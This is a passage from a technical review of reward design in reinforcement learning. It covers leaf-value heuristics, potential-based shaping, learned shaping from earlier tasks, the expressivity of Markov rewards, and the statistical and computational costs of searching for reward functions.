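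The usual reward is −1 per step. The best reward the researchers found was about −0.1 plus the height of the tip, and it helped at every resolution except the coarsest, k = 2. From many starting values of k, changing the reward helped more than any further change to k. Part of this gain must come from the height term, which indicates whether the agent is getting closer to the goal, while a constant −1 does not. The reward is a convenient way for a designer who has such a hint to give it to the agent.

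### Leaf values

For shallow planning there is a well-known repair, which Sorg traces to Shannon's work of 1950. The planner adds an estimate L of the reward still to come at the last state of each path it examines:

Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γᵗ r_F(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γᴴ L(s_H)

The states at the ends of the paths are the leaves of the look-ahead tree, so L is called a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*. If L is the true optimal value and the planner considers every possible outcome down to depth H, the correction is exact and no designed reward can do better. But a designer who already knew the true optimal values would have little need for deep planning.

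Planners for large problems also can't consider every outcome. They sample some, which introduces errors throughout the tree. A leaf value depends only on where a path ends, so it can't correct an error that depends on the route. Suppose two paths lead from s₁ to s₃, one through s₂ and the other through s₄, and earn the same fitness-based reward. L treats them identically, whereas a designed reward can penalize the one through s₄, perhaps because samples taken there are misleading. (Potential-based shaping with L as its potential has the same limitation, since it ranks paths exactly as the leaf values do.)

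Sorg compared the two methods in a small maze with pits that send the agent back to the start. His planner sampled two outcomes per action. Designed rewards beat learned leaf values at every depth and came close to optimal behavior. With the exact optimal values at the leaves, the planner did better when it looked one step ahead than when it looked three, because a deeper tree contains more sampling errors. The designed rewards had an advantage in this test because they had a separate number for each transition, while the leaf values had only one for each state.

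The comparison in Othello was fairer because both methods used the same 64 features, one for each square of the board. The planner simulated 100 lines of play per move. Designed rewards had no advantage over leaf heuristics when the planner looked two moves ahead, but they beat all the leaf heuristics when it looked 16 moves ahead. At 32 moves, the best designed reward was statistically indistinguishable from the best leaf heuristic. Sorg suspects that 100 simulations were too few for either method to work well at that depth.

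### Counting the cost of the search

All these comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the better reward, which the designer might have used for deeper planning instead. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore separate two claims in *Strong Mitigation*. *Weak mitigation* means only that a better reward exists for the agent. *Strong mitigation* means that an agent that uses part of its computation to look for a better reward outperforms one that uses all of it to plan with the original reward.

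To test the stronger claim, they built a nested agent. One component adjusts the reward during the agent's life, and the other plans with the current reward. For each limit on processor time per decision, they compared the best nested agent with the best conventional agent. The nested agent's score includes the period when it is still trying out poor rewards.

In a small foraging grid, the nested agent did better than a conventional agent when the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. It looked fewer steps ahead than the conventional agent could in the same time, but it used a better reward. Above 0.22 milliseconds the conventional agent did better, and once it could look 11 steps ahead it acted optimally. With a planner that samples paths and a model supplied in advance, the nested agent did better below about 8 milliseconds in a larger grid. The threshold was 2 milliseconds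 in a version with dark rooms, and 4 in a task where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger.

When the agents had to learn their own models, the nested agents won at every setting tested in the larger grid and in its dark-room version. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards for exploration, which helped the agents learn their models faster. The nested agent did not do well in the taxi task with a learned model.

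In Othello, the largest test, the nested agent at the deepest setting took nearly twice as long per move as a conventional agent with the same planning depth and number of simulations. It still did better than conventional agents given the same time, because it chose better moves with less planning.

So when computation is scarce, a better reward can improve performance even after counting the computation used to find it, and the benefit can disappear when computation is plentiful. This comparison counts only processor time per decision, not the work of the people who chose the reward features and tuned the nested agent's learning rate. On the other hand, each nested agent had to make up for the computation spent on its search within a single run. Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can also be worthwhile in practice if the designer keeps using the reward long enough to make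 up for the search.

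## Reward shaping, and rewards that change the problem

Several of the rewards found by search changed which policies were best. An older method, *reward shaping*, adds reward to an existing reward function so that the agent finds out sooner whether it is making progress. Its most widely used form cannot change which policies are best.

The need for such a restriction became clear in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

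Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to s′ the agent receives this extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor. Potential works like height on a hillside, where the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it again on the way down.

### A chain of three states

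Suppose a world has three states: A, B and a goal. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer could add a naive bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, or use potentials of 4 for A, 6 for B and 0 for the goal.

| | Original reward | With naive bonus | With potential-based shaping |
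|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Move from B to the goal | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Return from A, going straight to the goal | 9 | 14.7 | 5 |
| Return from A, going back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | −4 |

With the naive bonus, the best policy never reaches the goal. Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by 4 compared with the original reward, so going to the goal is still better by 9.

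The same thing happens with any potential and any route. Over two steps, the discounted extra reward is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Over T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If the episode ends at a goal, the designer makes the first term zero by setting the goal's potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

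Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. He also says that for the result to hold with a discount factor of 1, where γᵀ no longer shrinks, every policy must eventually reach a final state that yields no further reward.

(A planner that looks only H steps ahead keeps the term γᴴΦ(s_H), which is why shaping and leaf values rank paths identically.)

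Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form will change the best policy in some world, though not necessarily in every world. In the chain, a naive bonus of 2 would have been harmless, since going straight to the goal would return 12.8 and going back and forth only 10.5. But the designer would have to know the chain to work that out, and doesn't need to know it to use a potential safely.

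A safe potential may not help the agent learn. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which in the chain is 9 for A and 10 for B. Both moves towards the goal then give a reward of 0, and going back gives −1.9, so an agent that looks one step ahead already acts optimally. A designer who knew these values would have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess at them. In one grid world from the 1999 paper, each step gave a reward of −1 and moves went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers set each cell's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward from there to the goal.

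### The same effect from a different starting table

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner can get the same help as shaping provides without extra reward. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with a table Q₀(s, a) to one that receives only the original reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

Suppose both learners move from A to B in the chain, with Q₀ equal to zero everywhere. The first learner receives 1.4 when it expected 0, so its error is 1.4. The second receives no reward, but it moves from a state it values at 4 to one it values at 6, so its error is 0.9 × 6 − 4, which is also 1.4. The two tables therefore change by the same amount. Wiewiora proved by induction that this continues as long as both learners have the same experiences, so their entries keep differing by exactly Φ(s).

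They also behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between action values, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to every action available in a state. This covers the greedy rule, the rule that sometimes picks a random action, and the common "softmax" rule, which favours actions with higher values. The result extends to other algorithms that learn from errors in predicted reward, such as Sarsa. Wiewiora concluded that when the states are discrete, designers should fill in the starting table instead of using shaping. Shaping can still be useful with continuous states, where there may be no table to fill in.

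A potential acts like a table of starting values, so a bad potential can slow learning as much as a bad table. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. The search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but it takes only polynomial time if they are optimistic and the world is deterministic.

In the step condition of the Boxes experiment by Singh and colleagues, the best fitness-based reward gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.01 when it was hungry. With a discount factor of 0.99, a potential of 1 in every state adds 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, to the reward on every step. The best fitness-based reward is therefore the same as giving 0.51 for a meal and nothing otherwise, then adding this constant potential. So the fitness-based rewards in that comparison already had the benefit of the simplest kind of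 shaping. Singh and colleagues didn't search over potentials that differ between states, so they didn't test how well the best potential would have done, and their case against shaping rests on argument rather than experiment.

### Why preserving the best policy can be a drawback

The effect of starting values fades as the agent learns, so Singh and colleagues say that shaping rewards are "learned away". They show why this matters with the step condition, in which the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps.

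Suppose a designer gives half-open boxes a high potential. The agent receives a reward when it opens a box and loses it again when the box opens fully. It may open many boxes early in life, but as its table becomes more accurate, it learns that opening a box gains nothing overall. The extra rewards continue but no longer favour any action. The shaping would help only if the agent kept opening boxes until the food appeared. The reward found by search doesn't have this problem, because opening a box remains worthwhile however often the agent has done it.

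Shaping would fail from the start for the planner that searched three corridors for a hidden worm. Before every move, that planner works out the best policy for its mistaken model of the world. The cancellation holds for any sequence of states, including those that occur only in a mistaken model, so any potential based on the states in the planner's model would leave its choices unchanged. This agent benefited from a lasting change in its behavior, which shaping cannot provide.

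Sorg makes the more general point that the guarantee that the best policy will stay the best is of little use to an agent that can't reach that policy. In his maze experiments, planners with general rewards outperformed planners with learned potentials, which is direct evidence that restricting designers to potential-based shaping can hurt performance.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) describes the alternative as looking for rewards that "define a new problem". The new problem should be easier than the original and have a closely related solution. The form of such a reward does not ensure that the two solutions are closely related, so the designer has to test whether they are.

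### What the guarantee protects

A shaping reward that isn't derived from a potential can change which policy is optimal, as the thirst penalty in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment shows. The agent gains from drinking each time thirst returns, so if the penalty is too large, its best policy may be to stay by the water.

A designer could express the same preference as a potential that is lower by some amount k when the agent is thirsty. The agent would then gain k when it drinks and lose 0.99k when thirst returns. However large k is, drinking repeatedly earns no more total discounted extra reward than any other behavior from the same starting state. A large k could still distract an agent early in learning, but it couldn't make staying by the water the best policy.

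Other rewards found by search carry a similar risk. In the Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward for some of the shorter lifetimes penalized eating fish. If the designer later let that agent live longer without changing its reward, more learning would make it better at avoiding fish. A Q-learner with a shaped version of the designer's own reward would learn to fish, given enough time and exploration. Metoyer's agents could collect reward by resetting their internal needs, but shaping with a potential that depended on those needs would have cancelled that reward as the needs built up again.

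Designers still cite this risk as a reason to use potentials. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), for example, presents them as the solution to earlier shaping methods that changed optimal policies in unpredictable and harmful ways.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy only for the designer's original reward and the agent's own discount factor. If that reward leaves out something the designer cares about, shaping will not correct the omission. Shaping also does not guarantee how the agent will behave before it has learned the task. Potentials are therefore most attractive when the original reward states the objective well and the agent has time to learn it. The case for a reward that changes the problem is stronger when the agent will never get near the best policy, provided that somebody tests how the agent behaves under that reward.

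### Learning a potential from earlier tasks

A good potential approximates the optimal values, and in a task family those values differ from task to task.

In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) addressed this by having the agent learn its own shaping function from a series of related tasks. The approach uses two descriptions of each situation, which *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) defines more formally. *Problem-space* is the set of states the agent uses to learn one task, such as positions on a map of one building. *Agent-space* consists of sensor readings that mean the same thing in every task.

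Their example is a robot that looks for a source of heat in two buildings. The maps have nothing in common, so a value learned for a place in the first building is useless in the second. But the robot carries the same thermometer in both, and in the first building it can learn that high readings tend to occur near the goal.

A sensor is a function that takes the task and the current state and returns a number. Konidaris and colleagues call tasks *related* if they share at least one sensor, and *reward-linked* if their rewards also follow the same rule. Transferring values makes sense only between reward-linked tasks. If finding heat brought a high reward in one building and a low reward in the next, the thermometer reading would not help predict value.

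The agent solves each training task in problem-space, which gives it an estimated value for every state it visits. It then fits a function L that predicts these values from the sensor readings at the same states. In a new task, L provides the initial value estimate for each state the agent has not seen before. By Wiewiora's result, this amounts to using L as a potential.

(Singh and colleagues see a connection with their own work. The inverse-recency bonus in the three corridors depends on the agent's own history, which every world in the family provides, so it belongs to agent-space. They suggest that evolution may produce the distinction between the two spaces naturally.)

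Konidaris and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the agent steers a rod around obstacles until its tip touches a target. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives 1,000. They added five beacons whose signals weaken with distance and used these signals as the agent-space. The agent trained on workspaces of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units, with 100 or 150 attempts at each, and then faced a 40-by-40 workspace where L no longer changed. The shortest solution there took 69 steps.

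| Agent | Steps to reach the target for the first time |
|---|---|
| No earlier tasks | Over 100,000 |
| One training task, one beacon at the target | At most just over 70,000 |
| Six training tasks, one beacon at the target | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| One training task, three beacons around the target | At most just over 25,000 |

These averages over 50 runs leave out the steps spent on the training tasks. The improvement also appeared only in the first few attempts at the large task. The trained agents needed about as many attempts to settle on a good solution as agents whose tables started at a uniform 500, and slightly more than agents that started at 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that they had to unlearn some overly optimistic estimates.

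The beacons were an artificial aid, and the researchers had placed them where they would be informative. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the experiment with a single beacon and moved it part of the way from the target to a random point. When they moved it in both the training tasks and the test, the trained agent still reached the target sooner than an untrained one until the beacon was more than about 60 per cent of the way to the random point.

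A mismatch between training and test did more damage. If the beacon stood exactly at the target during training, the benefit in the test disappeared once the random point had half the weight. With a completely random beacon, a trained agent could take nearly four times as long as an untrained one to reach the target for the first time, and more training made this worse. In an earlier technical report, *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had not expected agents whose training went wrong to do much worse than agents without any shaping.

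Unless the beacon was completely random, however, the misled agents recovered after their first attempt and overtook the untrained agents within a few more. They recovered because L only supplied starting values, which experience in the new task then corrected. A permanent bonus for approaching the beacon would have kept attracting them to the wrong place.

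## What a single reward function can achieve across many tasks

Experience can correct an agent's starting values but not a reward function that stays fixed for life, so a designer who wants one function for a whole family of tasks has to get it right before the agent starts learning. Sometimes no reward function suits every environment. Even if a good one exists, a search that scores thousands of candidates on a sample of tasks may pick one that did well on that sample by chance.

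### Aims that no reward can express

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* of 2004 holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), using a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, knows what she wants and an agent, Bob, maximises whatever reward she gives him.

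They call what Alice wants a "task". Since the environments in a family are also tasks, "aim" is a clearer word for it. They consider three kinds:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides all deterministic policies into good and bad.
- A partial ordering of policies. Alice ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, for example to say that Bob should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or at least a halfway point within twenty.

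A reward function expresses an aim in an environment if the policies' returns from the start state agree with that aim. When the aim is a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy must have a lower return. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. The reward must be Markov, so it may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

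Suppose a world has two states, 1 and 2, and every action takes Bob to the other state. Alice wants him to take the same action in both and doesn't mind which. If Bob starts in state 1, his four policies have these returns, leaving out a factor of 1/(1 − γ²) that they share:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | r₁(a) + γr₂(a) |
| b | b | r₁(b) + γr₂(b) |
| a | b | r₁(a) + γr₂(b) |
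| b | a | r₁(b) + γr₂(a) |

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two, so the uniform policies can't both beat the mixed ones. If both uniform policies are optimal, the mixed ones are too. In general, the best action in a state depends only on what follows from it, not on what Bob does elsewhere, so if a and b are both optimal in each state, any policy that chooses between them is also optimal.

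Abel and colleagues use a two-state example where the task is to take a different action in each state. This is the same problem with the action names swapped in one state. They prove that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help. A more natural aim with the same defect is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is Bob's position.

Alice can get around this by adding Bob's previous action to the state and rewarding him for repeating it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper, suggests that when no reward expresses an aim, the state may lack something Bob needs. Singh and colleagues had already allowed rewards that depend on the agent's history, such as the inverse-recency bonus.

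Abel and his co-authors tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The fraction that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem is therefore not limited to the two-state case, but few designers would want a random set of policies, so the fractions are weak evidence about the aims people actually have.

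### Finding a reward, or finding that there is none

For a known environment, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It relies on how often each policy π takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

The return of the policy is then Σ r(s, a) ρ_π(s, a). The visit counts ρ are fixed once the environment and the policy are known, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards. "Policy g must beat policy f" becomes a linear inequality:

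Σ r(s, a) ρ_g(s, a) ≥ Σ r(s, a) ρ_f(s, a) + ε

Alice writes one inequality for each comparison and one equation for each pair of policies that must tie. She then solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, to find the rewards that make the margin ε as large as possible. Those rewards express the aim if the largest possible ε is positive, but if it is zero, no reward function does.

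Alice needs to compare the good policies only with the *fringe*, the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. In the grid with 144 states and six actions, each good policy has at most 144 × 5 = 720 such neighbours, out of 6¹⁴⁴ (about 10¹¹²) deterministic policies.

Comparing the good policies with the fringe is enough because Bob can turn any policy into the optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without the return ever falling. If the optimal policy were bad, a path to it from a good policy would pass through the fringe, and the return would fall there because every fringe policy is worse than every good one. The optimal policy must therefore be good. A path to it from a bad policy must also pass through the fringe, so the bad policy is no better than some fringe policy and is worse than every good one.

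The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of Alice's description of her aim, which may be enormous if many policies are acceptable. This assumes that rewards can take any value. If Alice can use only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The algorithm also does not account for how Bob learns. It can return a reward function that makes the right policy optimal but gives a Q-learner no useful guidance for most of its lifetime. The optimal reward problem takes the learner into account, and it has a solution even when no Markov reward expresses fitness exactly.

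### When environments conflict

The linear program also works for several environments with the same states and actions. Alice combines the inequalities from all of them and solves for a single set of rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that this method finds a reward function that expresses the aim in every environment if one exists, and otherwise shows that there is none.

They also prove that an aim can have a suitable reward in each environment separately but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose Bob chooses once between actions a and b. In the first environment, a leads to state X and b to state Y. In the second, a leads to Y and b to X. Alice wants Bob to choose a in both. If the reward depends only on the state he reaches, the first environment requires r(X) > r(Y) and the second requires r(Y) > r(X), so no such reward works in both. A reward that depends on the action,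 such as 1 for a and 0 for b, works in both.

Alice could not have told these rewards apart in the first environment alone, because the choice there is the same whether the reward is for X or for a. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a similar theorem about rewards that an agent infers from feedback. Even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave several rewards possible, and these can lead to different behavior in other environments.

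The right reward depends on what Alice cares about. If she wanted Bob to reach X, the reward on states would be correct in both environments, but the reward on actions would fail in the second. Similarly, rewards based on hunger and thirst carry over across the twelve worlds of the hungry and thirsty agent, while rewards for particular moves would not.

The best policy for a reward on states depends heavily on the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give equal weight to all possible transition probabilities for a given number of states and actions. For any reward function that isn't constant across the states, each deterministic policy is uniquely best in an equal share of these environments. With two states and two actions, each of the four policies is best in a quarter of them. As in Alice's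 example, their proof swaps the effects of the actions on which two policies differ, so that one policy takes the other's place. Real task families are much less varied, so a shared reward can still favor similar behavior across them.

Abel and his co-authors prove their theorem about conflict only for rewards on states, but suspect that conflicts also arise when rewards can depend on actions. A small example confirms this for orderings of policies. Bob starts in state 1 or state 2, chooses action a or b, and the episode ends. Alice ranks choosing a in both states first and b in both states last, and considers choosing b in just one state equally bad whichever state it is. Let d₁ and d₂ be the reward Bob loses by choosing b instead of a in states 1 and 2. If both starts are equally likely, Alice needs d₁ = d₂. If Bob starts in state 1 three times out of four, she needs d₂ = 3d₁. Both losses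 must be positive, so they can't satisfy both equations, and no single reward function works in both environments.

### Goals that don't mention an environment

Alice has trouble with slips because she states her aim as a ranking of policies, and a policy can have different consequences in different environments. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from preferences between histories, the sequences of observations and actions that Bob might go through. The environment determines which histories are possible, but not which are desirable.

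Because chance affects what happens, the preferences must cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. Four of the conditions on these preferences come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Alice can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers (independence). If she ranks A above B and B above C, she finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B (continuity).

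The fifth condition, which Bowling and his co-authors call temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. If the same step t comes before two histories, the difference in their worth must shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r, with a discount that may vary from step to step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

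Here u measures the worth of a history, and t·h is the history h with the step t placed before it.

Under the fifth condition, an earlier step may shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. Alice couldn't ask for the same action in both states because she prefers a to b after Bob has taken a, and b to a after he has taken b.

Neither r nor γ depends on the environment, so if Alice's preferences meet the five conditions, one reward function ranks Bob's policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions. This result doesn't apply to her ranking of slips, because that ranking doesn't correspond to a single set of preferences over histories. In one environment it implies that a slip in state 2 is as bad as a slip in state 1, and in the other that it is three times as bad.

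Reasonable people may reject some of the conditions. Suppose the operator of a driverless taxi wants the most deliveries subject to a limit on average risk. A risky plan that exceeds the limit on its own may satisfy it when mixed with a safe one. The operator's ranking can therefore reverse after mixing, which violates independence.

A preference for less variable results can violate the fifth condition. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. A designer who subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance prefers the second plan, but the agent must remember its first reward to follow that plan. Adding the first reward to the state solves the problem.

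Researchers dispute how much these exceptions matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single Markov reward can't express most aims in each of three classes: those with several objectives, those that involve risk, and "modal" aims, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues would reply that such aims break one of their stated conditions, so the two results are compatible. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that there is more than one possible rule for turning preferences over histories into preferences over policies. Bowling's group chose to judge a policy by whether its histories are eventually preferable and remain so.

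### The luck of the best candidate

A reward function that would work across a family of tasks is useful only if the designer can identify it. In the Boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 candidates and reported averages over 200 lives. Suppose, contrary to what they found, that every candidate had a true average fitness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that single lives varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 200 lives would have a standard error of about 0.014. The highest of the 54,000 averages would typically be 0.56, which is 4.3 standard errors above the true value. A second search would probably produce a different winner with a similar score.

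A more general bound doesn't require any assumption about how scores vary within their range. The following calculation is the report's own arithmetic and doesn't come from Singh and colleagues. For one candidate with n independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average score is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With N candidates, the chance that at least one average is this far off is no larger than the sum of the N separate chances. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if all the candidates face the same worlds. Setting the sum to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, gives

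ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

For 54,000 candidates, 200 runs each and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the error is

ε = √( ln(2,160,000) / 400 ) ≈ 0.19

So, with 95 per cent confidence, every measured average is within 0.19 of its true value, as a fraction of the fitness range. The winner's true fitness could be up to 0.38 below the best candidate's, if luck raised the winner's score by 0.19 and lowered the best candidate's by the same amount.

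The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, because that number appears inside a logarithm. Even with a single candidate, the error would be about 0.10. Testing every reward function with ten learning settings would raise it only from 0.19 to 0.21. The error also falls slowly with more runs, since halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 73,000 runs per candidate, or nearly four billion lives in total.

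The bound is pessimistic because it allows for scores at both extremes of the range. When scores vary less, the error is smaller, as in the example with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The runs must be independent draws from the task family. If a designer has only two worlds and runs each candidate a thousand times in both, the scores for those two worlds will be precise, but the sample still contains only two worlds. Even for one candidate, the formula gives an error of 0.96 with n = 2, almost the whole range.

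### Why held-out tasks are the proper test

Fresh runs in the same worlds, like Metoyer's retests, correct for lucky results in the original runs. Detecting whether a reward depends on something peculiar to those worlds requires testing it in worlds that weren't used to choose it.

A held-out test also removes the penalty for searching. The designer chooses one reward function before seeing the new tasks, so N is 1 no matter how many candidates the search tried. With 200 independently drawn held-out tasks and one run on each, the error is about 0.10.

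This works only once, because if the designer dislikes the result, changes the reward and tests it again on the same tasks, those tasks have become part of the search. The same applies when a person adjusts a reward by hand after watching each trial, even if nobody counts the candidate rewards.

A held-out test also doesn't measure performance in worlds outside the family, where the loss depends on how different the new worlds are. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and Habib (2026) study agents that reuse policies from earlier tasks and derive a performance guarantee that weakens as the transition probabilities of the old and new tasks diverge.

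### Average and worst-case performance

The optimal reward problem ranks reward functions by their average fitness over the family. A designer who can't accept failure in any world might instead rank them by their fitness in the world where they do worst:

r_worst = arg max_{r ∈ R} min_M 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

Suppose a family has ten equally likely worlds, with food in the north-east corner in nine of them, and two candidate rewards lead to these fitness scores:

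| Reward function | Nine worlds | Tenth world | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a bonus for the north-east corner | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Without the bonus | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first reward, which includes the bonus, is the better choice by average fitness but not by worst-case fitness. The average depends on how likely each world is, so the first reward would lose its lead if the tenth world came up more than a fifth of the time. The worst case doesn't depend on these probabilities, which helps when the designer doesn't know them, but a single extreme world can determine the result. If some world contained no food, every reward function would have a worst case of zero, and the designer could not use the criterion to choose between them. One remedy is to measure how far each reward falls short of the best attainable fitness in each world, and choose the reward whose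 largest shortfall is smallest.

The guarantee for the optimal reward carries over: the winner's worst case can't be lower than that of the fitness-based reward.

Estimating the worst case takes more data than estimating the average, because the designer needs a reliable score for every world. With about 33 runs per world, as in the Boxes experiment, the same bound gives an error of about 0.50 of the fitness range, compared with 0.19 for the average. Held-out tasks are also less informative about the worst case, since they may not include the worst world. A sample of 20 tasks has a 36 per cent chance of missing a world that comes up one time in twenty.

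The criterion can also change what kind of behavior is best. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), which studies agents that don't know which of several environments they are in, describes two environments where one action earns +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and another action does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst case of −1, while one that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0 in both environments. No Markov reward can make the coin toss strictly better than both fixed actions, because its expected reward is an average of theirs. An agent that can try an action, see the result and choose again gains less from randomizing, so this limitation matters most when the agent has no time to learn.

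A designer may be uncertain about the agent as well as the world. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer with a limited budget of extra rewards, such as a network defender who places decoys to mislead an attacker. The attacker may break ties in an unhelpful way, value the decoys differently from what the defender expected, or fail to choose its best option. A small mistake about any of these can leave the defender much worse off, because the attacker's best plan can change abruptly when its rewards change slightly. The researchers look for an allocation that still works when the defender is somewhat wrong about the attacker. They prove that one exists whenever the defender could get the best possible result from a cooperative attacker without spending the whole budget.

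## The cost of exhaustive search, and cheaper searches

Whether a designer ranks reward functions by average or by worst-case fitness, somebody has to measure the fitness. The direct method trains agents with every candidate on a list, and its cost in simulated steps is a product of four numbers:

steps = N × M × T × K

N is the number of candidate reward functions, M the number of sampled worlds in which each one is tried, T the length of a life, and K the number of settings of the learning parameters, such as the learning rate and the exploration rate. If a reward function is a table with m entries and each entry can take L values, N = Lᵐ.

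The counts below are arithmetic from published settings, and the researchers don't report them. In the step condition of the Boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues had 54,000 candidates and lives of 20,000 steps. If every candidate ran in 200 worlds, that makes

54,000 × 200 × 20,000 = 2.16 × 10¹¹ steps

for a single setting of the learning parameters. A computer that simulates a million steps per second would need two and a half days for this, and 25 days for ten settings.

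The search was this short only because it tried few values for each entry. The reward functions have seven entries, and 54,000 candidates is fewer than 5⁷, so each entry had fewer than five values on average. With 21 values per entry, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there would be 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, candidates, and the same computer would need about 228 years. Even that grid would have missed the best reward function found in the step condition, which contains the values −0.05 and −0.01. Singh and colleagues had learned from earlier trials which values were worth listing, and the formula leaves out that work.

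The number of entries matters more than the number of levels. Sorg's reward functions for Fish-or-Bait had three entries, so 39 levels for each gave only 59,319 candidates, about as many as in the Boxes experiment. A fourth entry would have brought the total to 2.3 million.

M and T are hard to reduce. Fewer worlds make the scores noisier, and a shorter life can change which reward is best, as in Fish-or-Bait, where the best reward switched from worms to fish at 26,000 steps. Most savings therefore have to come from reducing N. Singh and his co-authors did not try to do this. They called finding the true optimum "usually intractable" and said that they were not concerned with efficiency, although they noted in their 2009 paper that a better search could exploit structure in the space of reward functions.

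### Candidates a search can skip

Different reward functions can produce the same behavior. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, every return is 10 times as large, and the same policies are best. A planner that computes the best policy for its model will act as before. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero will too, if it takes the action with the highest entry except for occasional random moves. Each correction to the table is 10 times as large, so every entry is too, and the same actions have the highest entries.

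For agents like these, only the ratios between rewards matter, so the search can cover directions in the space of weights instead of every point in it. The best weights for the planner in the three corridors were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for inverse recency. Their squares add up to 1, so the pair specifies only a direction.

This shrinks the search a lot when there are few weights. Two weights with 21 levels each give 441 combinations, but only 80 of them lie on the edge of the square, where at least one weight is 1 or −1, and those 80 cover the directions at about the same resolution. With seven weights, it only cuts the search roughly in half, because 907 million of the 1.8 billion combinations have at least one weight of 1 or −1.

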